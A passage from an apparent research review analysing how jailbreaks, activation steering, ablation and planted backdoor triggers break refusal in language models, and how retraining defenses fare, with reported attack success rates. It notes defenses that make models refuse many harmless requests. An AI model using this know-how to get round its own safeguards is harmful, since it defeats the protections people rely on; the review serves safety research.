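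Here the steering also covered the request tokens, which a suffix can't affect. A prefix can affect them, but Akar found that prefixes imitated steering poorly there. With German as the target behavior, prefixes succeeded on 60% of prompts when they had to match the steering only on the template tokens, and on 33% when they also had to match it on the request tokens.

A text attack can be universal without reproducing these activations. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with one short, fixed input on 572 harmful requests. The input controls how the reply begins, so it isn't a suffix in the usual sense. On Llama 3.1 8B, the input succeeded on 98.1% of requests and steering succeeded on all of them. The average suffix from Ben-Tov's first search worked on 2.1% of requests to the same model.

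Part of that difference comes from the judge, which checked only for refusal phrases and counted 39.7% of replies as successes even without an attack. But that baseline can't explain the rise to 98.1%. Llama 3.1 8B has at least one weakness to text inputs that is shared across many requests, and the standard suffix search rarely found anything comparable.

A version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations showed the opposite result. The fixed input never worked on it, while steering its activations worked on 91% of requests. An activation edit can therefore defeat refusal even when a particular universal input fails. Mishra and colleagues tested only one text input in this comparison, so another universal input might still work on the model.

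### Why success and failure carry different weight

A universal input that works on new kinds of request is good evidence that the model's refusals of those requests share a weakness. Failing to find such an input is weaker evidence that they don't, especially if the search is unreliable.

In a hypothetical case, a successful search for a universal suffix is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose the search succeeds on half of models with localized refusal and 5% of those with distributed refusal, and a researcher initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. Success would raise the probability that refusal is localized from 50% to 91%, while failure would lower it only to 34%.

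Suppose a better search succeeds on 95% of models with localized refusal and still on only 5% of the others. A failure would then lower the probability that a model's refusal is localized from 50% to 5%. The results from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the standard suffix search is much less reliable than this.

Soft suffixes for refusal would help explain why ordinary suffixes fail. If soft suffixes worked on new categories of harm in a model where ordinary ones failed, the likely obstacle would be the restriction to real tokens. If soft suffixes also failed, even though ablation still worked, it would be more likely that refusal depends on activations that no suffix can change enough.

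## Do different kinds of jailbreak disable the same mechanism?

Most of the gibberish suffixes compared so far came from similar searches, which may be why they resemble one another. Other jailbreaks put the request inside a story, disguise it as code, or use a second model to reword it until the target model answers. If refusal depends on one narrow mechanism, all of these attacks should disable it.

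### One vector against many attacks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well enough, they ran 282 requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the user's message. This average is a *jailbreak vector*, the typical shift in activations that one type of jailbreak causes.

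The vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. They were much less similar to two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak.

The team then reran successful jailbreaks, subtracting a jailbreak vector at every token. The table shows the share that still worked, averaged over vectors and jailbreak types.

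| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Even the vector from adversarial suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the three models where it was tested, although these suffixes share no wording with role-play prompts.

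This is strong evidence that one change can reverse many attacks, but weaker evidence that the attacks work in the same way. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations toward those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses, and a strong enough push in that direction might stop any jailbreak, however it works. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, by as much as 16 points, and Qwen was the model in which almost no jailbreak still worked.

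The middle column gives the results after removing a harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed this direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewordings of them. Removing it made almost no difference in MPT, but in the other four models the vectors became much less effective, though they still worked better than random ones. In those four models, most of the shared effect therefore seems to involve perceived harm. The rest could come from something else the vectors share, or from aspects of perceived harm that a single direction doesn't capture.

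How much a jailbreak reduced perceived harm poorly predicted how often it worked. Asking for a poem caused one of the largest reductions, but succeeded on only 33% of requests with Vicuna 13B. A role-play prompt that reduced perceived harm less in Qwen succeeded on about 96%.

### Less refusal or more agreement?

A jailbreak could weaken the signal for refusing or strengthen the signal for agreeing. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) measured both signals under seven attack methods in five models. It looked for components that directly favor a word such as "Sorry" over one such as "Sure" at the start of the reply, or the reverse. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. In the table, an output of 1 is the usual level on harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement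 head.

| Input to Llama 2 7B | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewording by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rule-based rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (rule-based rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved prompts) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
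| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components, to different degrees. The figures for this model suggest that not every jailbreak does both. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head almost unchanged and strengthened only the agreement head. GPTFuzz did nearly the opposite, and AutoDAN had a modest effect on the refusal head and little on the agreement head. The GCG result also differs from the case study of Qwen 1.8B, where a suffix sharply reduced the output of the eight heads that contributed most to refusal, so a single head may not represent the whole mechanism.

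The same attack can also affect closely related models differently. ReNeLLM lowered the refusal head to 0.38 in Llama 2 7B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B. Vicuna is a Llama model with further training, and its two main heads are in the same places as Llama's. All five models in the study are Llama models or descendants of them, so a pattern they share could be peculiar to that family.

Some convergence between jailbreaks is unavoidable in this kind of measurement, because the team chose the heads for their effect on words like "Sorry" and "Sure", and any jailbreak that makes a model open with agreement must shift the balance between such words. Convergence on a component that acts well before the model chooses a word would be more surprising.

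Some jailbreaks succeed even though the model starts its response with a refusal. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head in Llama 2 7B was clearly active when the model began to refuse, but the head's activity faded after the first few words and the model answered the request. A researcher who measured the head only at the end of the prompt would have predicted a refusal.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

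Zhao and colleagues found a harm direction at the end of the user's message and a separate refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Removing the template tokens also made models refuse harmful requests much less often, as we would expect if part of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

An attack could therefore make the request look harmless to the model, or it could leave the model's recognition of harm intact but keep it from leading to refusal. The reply would be the same in both cases.

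The harm signal stays strong in some jailbreaks, so Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector and tested it on successful jailbreaks. On persuasion attacks against a Qwen 2 model, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harm signal evidently remained in the attacked model in most of those cases.

They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do. This is consistent with many detectors feeding one path to refusal.

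*HARC* used a similar pair of directions to compare three jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest differences appeared in a late layer, the 27th:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (an invented persona) | remains | suppressed |
| PAIR (rewording) | suppressed | remains |
| CodeAttack (disguise as code) | suppressed | suppressed |

PAIR is hard to reconcile with the idea that every jailbreak switches off the refusal direction. It succeeded while the refusal signal was active at the end of the prompt, and in Llama 2 7B it did not affect the main refusal head. Perhaps the model starts to refuse and then answers anyway, as in the AutoDAN example, or perhaps enough pressure to agree can outweigh an intact refusal signal.

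The harm signal also returned while the model was writing its reply, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. So even a jailbreak that hides the harm in a request hides it only temporarily, but by the time the signal returns, the model is usually already complying.

The depth of the measurements could explain some of the apparent disagreement between these results and the finding that jailbreaks reduce perceived harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and separate only in later layers. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery built their vectors in middle layers, where a "harmfulness" direction may contain much of the refusal signal. A drop along that direction could mean that the model no longer recognizes the harm, or that it still recognizes the harm but is no longer about to refuse.

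### Predicting whether an unfamiliar attack will work

The main evidence against a common mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts, more than 10,000 of them, on five models. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

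When the training and test data included the same jailbreak methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The probes were then trained on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy was between 41% and 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was below 65% for every model except Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. Guessing would give about 50% on balanced data.

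Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt. If all jailbreaks worked by lowering one signal, a probe that had learned to detect that signal should have handled a new attack.

But the probes may have learned only to recognize each method's style. Suppose half the training examples come from a method that works 90% of the time and half from a method that works 10% of the time. A probe that recognized only style would be right 90% of the time, but it couldn't predict when a third method would succeed, even if all three methods suppressed exactly the same direction. To rule this out, researchers could train and test probes within a single method, where style can't predict success, and then check whether those probes transfer to other methods.

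Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect. Their own interventions provide some evidence of this. They used the probes to adjust activations on 100 plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Averaged over the five models, compliance was 21% without intervention. With the best type of probe, it rose to 41% when they pushed toward predicted success and fell to 5% when they pushed toward predicted failure. That probe had therefore learned something that affects compliance well beyond the attacks in its training data.

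The best type was a small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a single direction allows. With linear probes, the corresponding rates were 28% and 15%. The neural-network method also computes a separate adjustment for each input, so it could exploit a different weakness for each request. The result therefore doesn't restore the case for one shared direction.

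### Six changes that restore refusal

Averages over many prompts can hide how an individual jailbreak works. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse a particular jailbreak. Its method, LOCA, starts with two versions of a request, a plain one that the model refuses and a jailbroken one that it answers. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations on both versions into features.

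LOCA estimates which single feature, at which token, would do most to bring back the first word of the refusal if it were set to its value from the plain version. It makes that change and repeats the process, recalculating the estimates each time because one change can make another unnecessary.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method needed an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. In Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine, and it became reliable only from around layer 36. Two earlier methods, which didn't choose features separately for each token, usually failed even after 20 changes.

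One jailbreak told Llama it was in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to buy illegal firearms. At layer 11, it was enough to strengthen a feature for harmful requests at a template token and weaken a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark in the user's message to restore refusal. The jailbreak seems to have both hidden the harm and made the request look like ordinary programming.

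At layer 3, the same jailbreak required five changes, which were harder to interpret. The last change strengthened a feature associated with generally harmless questions, yet it caused the model to refuse. A feature's label summarizes the text that activates the feature most strongly, so the label can be a poor guide to what the feature does in a particular prompt.

We can't conclude from this that every jailbreak has its own mechanism. LOCA explains one prompt at a time, and different prompts have different tokens to change, so its explanations would differ even if every change contributed to the same refusal direction. Counting how often the same features recur across attack methods would be a better test of convergence. LOCA's main measure also considers only the first word, so it could count a response as a refusal even if the model then helps anyway.

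In Llama's early layers, most of the changes were at tokens in the user's message. By layer 15, they had shifted toward the template tokens and punctuation. Information about the request seems to collect at fewer positions as it moves through the model, which would leave dissimilar attacks fewer places to differ.

### Random vectors can also break refusal

All of these methods look for a mechanism that jailbreaks target. But a model might also stop refusing because its activations were disturbed in a way that wasn't aimed at any particular mechanism. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this by adding random vectors to the activations at nearly every token.

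Without steering, the models refused all 100 requests in the test. When steered with random vectors, they complied 1 to 13% of the time, depending on the model and the request. A moderate setting, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by less than one point, produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. The rate ranged from 13% for fraud to 0.1% for economic harm, so the model is probably closer to answering some requests than others even before steering.

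Vectors with a harmless meaning did about as well. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and 817 of the features broke refusal on at least one of the 100 requests. The most effective feature worked on 35 of them and was associated with verbs such as "might" and "could". A feature that worked on one category of harm was usually not much more likely than average to work on another.

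The most harmful features were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.027. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the features don't work simply by opposing that direction. However, a perpendicular vector can still weaken the refusal signal, because transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them. If we add a perpendicular vector 0.75 times as long as the original activation, the new activation is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long. Rescaling then reduces every original component, including the one along the refusal direction, to 80% of its former strength. If the added vector is twice as long as the activation, 45% remains. This could explain some of the refusals that random vectors remove, although nobody has tested it here.

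The team also made a universal attack out of random vectors. They tried up to 1,000 on a single request about making a bomb, kept 20 that worked, averaged them, and tested the resulting vector on the other 99 requests. Across models, it produced on average about four times as much compliance as random vectors did. Falcon3 7B's compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's roughly doubled to 50.4%, but on Qwen 2.5 32B the averaged vector produced less compliance than random ones.

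Universality is still some evidence of how narrow refusal is, even when the attack is built from noise, because the random vectors are selected before they are averaged. Twenty random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so their average is only about 1/√20, or 0.22, times as long as each of them. Scaling the average back to full length makes any small component they share about 4.5 times as large. Without selection, the vectors would have no shared component, and their average would be just another random vector.

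So the averaged vector's success on new requests is evidence that the 20 vectors had something useful in common. For Falcon3 7B, the gap between 5.7% and 63.4% suggests a shared sensitive direction, and resembles the gap between random and optimized perturbations in image classifiers. The 5.7% measures general fragility. We don't know whether the shared direction is the refusal direction, because the reported cosines are for the autoencoder features, not the averaged vectors. For Qwen 2.5 32B, there is no evidence of a shared direction.

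Random vectors also disturb the model more than random text does. They change activations throughout the prompt and the reply, often by an amount comparable to the size of the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, random strings barely affected the refusal signal. So if a suffix works on many requests where random strings fail, general fragility alone is unlikely to explain its success.

### Different routes to a weak refusal signal

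The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if jailbreaks weaken refusal in different ways but often have the same effect near the start of the reply. Subtracting one attack's vector would then stop other attacks by restoring a signal they all weaken. A method such as LOCA would find different changes in different prompts because it detects how each attack weakened the signal.

Ordinary prompts can weaken the refusal signal too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about hazardous subjects in open-ended and multiple-choice form. For questions the model usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine with the refusal direction fell from about 0.12 to below 0.04 when the same questions had lettered answers. Harmless questions scored 0.03. Silencing ten attention heads that help choose the letter raised the probability of a refusal's opening word from under 1%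 to about 5%, while silencing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Picking a letter apparently competed with refusal, although the prompts didn't disguise the harm. The evidence from Qwen3 8B was weaker.

The poor transfer of probes fits this account least well. A shared signal at the end of the prompt should have helped the probes predict whether new attacks would succeed. They may have missed it because they relied on the style of each attack method, or because the main versions of the probes averaged activations over all layers and blurred a signal that is clear in only a few. PAIR is a different kind of exception because it can succeed while the refusal signal is still strong.

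A more direct test would restore only the refusal signal, and only at the template tokens, in many kinds of successful jailbreak. If the same small change made the model refuse in every case, the attacks would share a bottleneck at those tokens, whatever they did earlier. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* tried a similar intervention only on role-play jailbreaks, where its success depended heavily on the scenario.

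## What happens to universal attacks when refusal is retrained to be narrower or broader?

The comparisons so far used models as their developers left them. Retraining allows a stronger test because the experimenter chooses whether to spread refusal out or concentrate it. Either change should alter the effects of both ablation and universal attacks.

None of the studies that retrained refusal reports a universality score. They mostly ran suffix searches or applied human-written jailbreak templates. A template is a universal attack because it stays the same for every request, but nobody optimized these templates against the retrained models.

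### Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first restored the refusal signal in four kinds of successful jailbreaks, including suffixes and templates. At each layer, they reset the activation along the refusal direction to its average on the same requests without a jailbreak. Attack success fell sharply for all four kinds in three models. This suggests a shared bottleneck, although a strong enough push toward refusal might stop any attack, as with subtracting jailbreak vectors.

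They then built ablation into training. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and in some training passes they removed the refusal direction from its activations. Because training keeps changing the activations, they recomputed the direction every four steps. They also trained the model to answer harmless requests, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Each figure is the percentage of requests that got harmful help.

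| Model and training | No attack | Ablation | Suffix search | Fixed templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 4.9 | 50.8 | 28.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, with ablation | 7.6 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 13.5 | 70.0 | 57.5 | 15.3 |
| Mistral 7B, with ablation | 5.8 | 21.1 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 7B, ordinary | 5.1 | 44.2 | 54.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 7B, with ablation | 5.2 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 |

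The success rates of ablation and suffix searches fell by more than half in every model. The template results are much less informative, because ordinary refusal training had already cut the templates' success from 73% of requests on the original Mistral model to near the rate without an attack. Only a new search for universal attacks could show whether training with ablation removed a shared weakness or just made these templates obsolete.

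Yu and colleagues didn't measure how many dimensions the new refusals used, but their sample replies offer a hint. Under ablation, the retrained Llama still opened in a cheerful, cooperative tone but then declined. Many of the suffixes that still worked got the model to answer in another language or in slang, whereas the refusal direction was defined using plain English requests.

Later tests have cast doubt on the method. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied it to eight models with its published settings and scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. After ablation, the retrained models averaged 0.64, worse than the original models' 0.46. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that directions recomputed during training were unstable. After ablation, their version with recomputed directions still complied with 76% of requests, while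 a version with one fixed direction almost never complied.

### Refusing after the first few words

Refusal can also be narrow in which part of the reply it affects. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the reply. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 69% of their test requests, but to only 2% when they started its reply with a short apology and refusal.

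We can see why this is fragile by splitting the probability of a harmful reply h to a request x into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Training can make a harmful response very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. An attacker who supplies that token, or makes it likely, then faces little further resistance.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples, half of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Before this training, *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply, succeeded on 42% of requests with five tokens and 57% with forty. Afterward, it succeeded on 3% and 5%. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another.

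They didn't report an ablation test, but Xie and colleagues ran one on models trained in the same way. They also trained models to refuse while the program removed a fixed refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Ablation | Prefilling | Suffix search | Fixed templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chat model | 92.5 | 86.8 | 24 | 7.0 |
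| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62 | 3.0 |
| Refusal after harmful openings | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50 | 4.5 |
| Refusal under random ablation | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.0 |

Training on harmful openings stopped nearly all prefilling attacks but did little against ablation, and random ablation did the reverse. Suffix attacks still succeeded 50% of the time with either method alone, but only 2% of the time with both. A suffix search may be able to exploit either weakness, in which case fixing only one would do little good. A researcher who tested the fourth model only with ablation would have concluded that its refusals were extremely robust.

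In Gemma 7B, training on harmful openings reduced suffix success from 40% to 2%, but ablation still worked on 77% of requests, the same as after ordinary refusal training. Refusal now covered more of the reply's tokens but was still narrow in activation space. A suffix search that aims for an agreeable opening depends heavily on what the model does next, so it isn't surprising that the training weakened suffixes but not ablation.

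Training a model against one of these weaknesses can also reduce the other. Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to keep refusing, including after prefilled openings, without ablating anything during training. Its harm score under ablation was 0.43, compared with 0.80 for the original model.

Follow-up work has extended refusal further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models also resisted prefilling better. But a refusal that can start anywhere in a reply may still depend on information at a few positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that, deep into a harmful reply, the harm was much clearer in the model's activations at re-inserted assistant-header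 tokens than at the reply's own tokens.

### How much ablation during training is enough?

Xie and colleagues also varied how often the program removed the refusal direction. The program chose each layer with probability p, then each token within a chosen layer with probability p, so at p = 0.5 it removed the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token. All these versions of Llama 3 8B also trained on harmful openings. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

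| p | Ablation | Suffix search | Harmless requests refused |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 77.7 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 34 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 22 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 49.5 |

Suffix success fell by more than half between p = 0 and p = 0.3, while ablation remained almost as effective. Ablation's effectiveness then collapsed between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Resistance to the two attacks did not improve together, which suggests they measure different quantities. A likely reason is that a suffix only weakens the refusal signal, so a model trained with the signal partly missing can still refuse. Ablation removes the signal everywhere, and refusing without it seems to require much more training.

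At the highest settings, the model refused up to half of the harmless requests. A model that refuses nearly everything will resist both ablation and suffixes even if its way of recognizing harm is no more distributed, so attack success rates after retraining are hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

### Longer refusals and hidden directions

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, so they trained three models to refuse at greater length. The training data paired 4,289 harmful requests with replies containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal, and then the ethical reasons for it. It also included 5,711 harmless examples.

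| Model | Refusal after ablation, original | Refusal after ablation, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Ablation also damaged the retrained models' other abilities more than the original models'. The retrained Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of its replies were no longer coherent. The original Llama's score fell from 47.5% to 46.8%. Retraining may have entangled refusal with other abilities, but removing a poorly chosen direction could cause the same damage.

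Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the retrained models' resistance to a gap between activations on harmful and harmless requests that survives ablation. The gap shrank less in the retrained models, but its size can't be the whole explanation. After ablation, the gap was wider in the original Llama (83 units) than in the retrained one (61 units), yet the original refused only a fifth of harmful requests while the retrained model refused 93%.

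The experiment also has no control model trained on short refusals to the same requests. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that such training would explain only a small part of the effect, since it lowered the success of ablation on Llama 2 7B from 90% to 73%. Another possible explanation is that the longer replies delayed the decision to refuse. A model that always starts with a neutral overview doesn't have to decide whether to refuse at the template tokens, where researchers usually look for the refusal direction. Refusal might then be just as narrow as before but occur later in the response.

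Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test attacks through the input, so their results are evidence only about ablation. They caution that jailbreaks may still work.

Brugere and colleagues' own method, INSEP, shows more directly how ablation can fail without telling us that refusal has spread out. It trains the model to reduce the *separability* of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction:

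d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups' readings along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of those readings. When the groups overlap, the difference between their averages no longer identifies a useful direction to remove. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The retraining worked well against ablation. Averaged over the eight models, the harm score after ablation was 0.08, compared with 0.46 for the original models. In Llama 3.2 1B, readings along the refusal direction now separated harmful requests from harmless ones no better than chance. Readings along another direction, which took the spread of each group into account, still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but ablating that direction didn't stop the model from refusing either. The model still represented the difference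 between harmful and harmless requests, but neither direction controlled whether it refused.

Some of the resistance depended on which token positions the attacker searched. INSEP reduced separability only at the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker search the last five tokens as well as the layers, the worst-case harm score in this model was 0.33. Training on all five positions lowered it to 0.13. A low score after ablation may therefore mean either that refusal has spread out or that the usual procedure no longer finds the right direction.

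### Can a narrower signal be more robust?

*Latent adversarial training* also works on activations, but doesn't assume that the refusal direction is the weak point. It searches for small changes to the model's activations that would make it comply with a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse despite them. We might expect this to spread refusal over more dimensions.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in Llama 2 7B. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the harmless request's activations from the harmful one's in each pair, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. They compared the original chat model with two retrained versions, one trained against changes to its activations at layer 4 and the other against changes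 to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

| Version | Variation along the top two directions | Refusal after ablation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original chat model | 54% | 20.4% |
| Trained against changes to input vectors | 49% | 38.1% |
| Trained against changes at layer 4 | 74% | 16.9% |

Less refusal survived ablation in the versions with more concentrated differences. This is only suggestive, since it comes from three versions of one model, and the gap between 20.4% and 16.9% could be chance. Ablating the refusal direction from the latent-trained version also worked best in all three versions, which fits the idea that training had made the direction cleaner.

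Abbas and colleagues didn't test attacks through the input, but other studies did on Llama 3 8B. Yu and colleagues found that latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 27% to 9%, but that of ablation only from 53% to 45%. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell from 24% to 2% for suffixes and from 87% to zero for prefilling, but only from 92.5% to 91% for ablation. Brugere and colleagues found a similar difference across eight models, with harm scores of 0.003 under prefilling and 0.44 under ablation. However, their smallest model had learned to refuse 86% of harmless requests, so some of its resistance was indiscriminate.

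These results make it likely that refusal can stay narrow, or even become narrower, while the model becomes much harder to attack with text. They don't quite prove it, because concentration was measured and the input attacks were run on different models, with somewhat different versions of the training.

In the toy model of refusal, a simple explanation is that training may strengthen a single detector's reading, which makes the reading harder to suppress with text but no harder to ablate. Text attacks can also weaken for reasons outside the refusal signal. For example, damping unusually strong attention stopped most suffixes.

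No 2026 study seems to run both ablation and a fresh search for universal suffixes on the same retrained models. Brugere and colleagues list the attacks used in the original papers on eight defenses. Four of those papers used a suffix search, but the list names no universal suffix. Mishra and colleagues came closest by testing a hardened Llama 3 8B with steering, but they used only one existing universal input. Searching for shared and tailored suffixes before and after retraining would show whether the ratio of their success rates changes when refusal is altered in a known way.

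### A planted universal trigger

Researchers can also give a model a narrow weakness on purpose and check whether others can find it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. A reward model learns from these ratings to favor harmful replies when the string is present, and the chat model then learns from the reward model. The chat model behaves safely until someone adds the string, which works as a universal jailbreak even on requests that weren't in the training data.

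Planting such a key was fairly hard. The annotator had to mislabel about 5% of the ratings for the key to still work in the finished chat model, although mislabeling 0.5% was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy on requests with the trigger from 75% to 44%. The choice of trigger made little difference to the reward model.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to recover keys of this kind. The organizers planted a different trigger in each of five versions of Llama 2 7B, using a much higher share of mislabeled data to make the triggers strong. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies to new requests as harmful as possible.

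The best of the 12 entries achieved 91% of the planted triggers' combined effect, the second 84% and the third 65%. Four did no better than random strings. Teams reached at least half of the planted trigger's effect in only 27 of the 60 entry-model pairs (counting two missing strings as failures), even though every model had a working trigger.

The two leading teams also had help that researchers usually lack. All five models came from the same base model, so the teams could compare them and look for tokens whose internal vectors had changed by an unusual amount. The organizers had given hints about what the triggers looked like. Even so, the teams recovered just one of the five triggers exactly, and another except for its last character. On the fifth model, only these two teams reached half of the planted effect.

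A universal weakness can therefore depend on a few tokens and still be hard to find, which is another reason not to conclude much from a failed search. A successful search can also be misleading. On one model, the winning team's string scored higher than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. The string may have activated the planted mechanism by another route or exploited a weakness the organizers hadn't planted, and its score doesn't indicate which.
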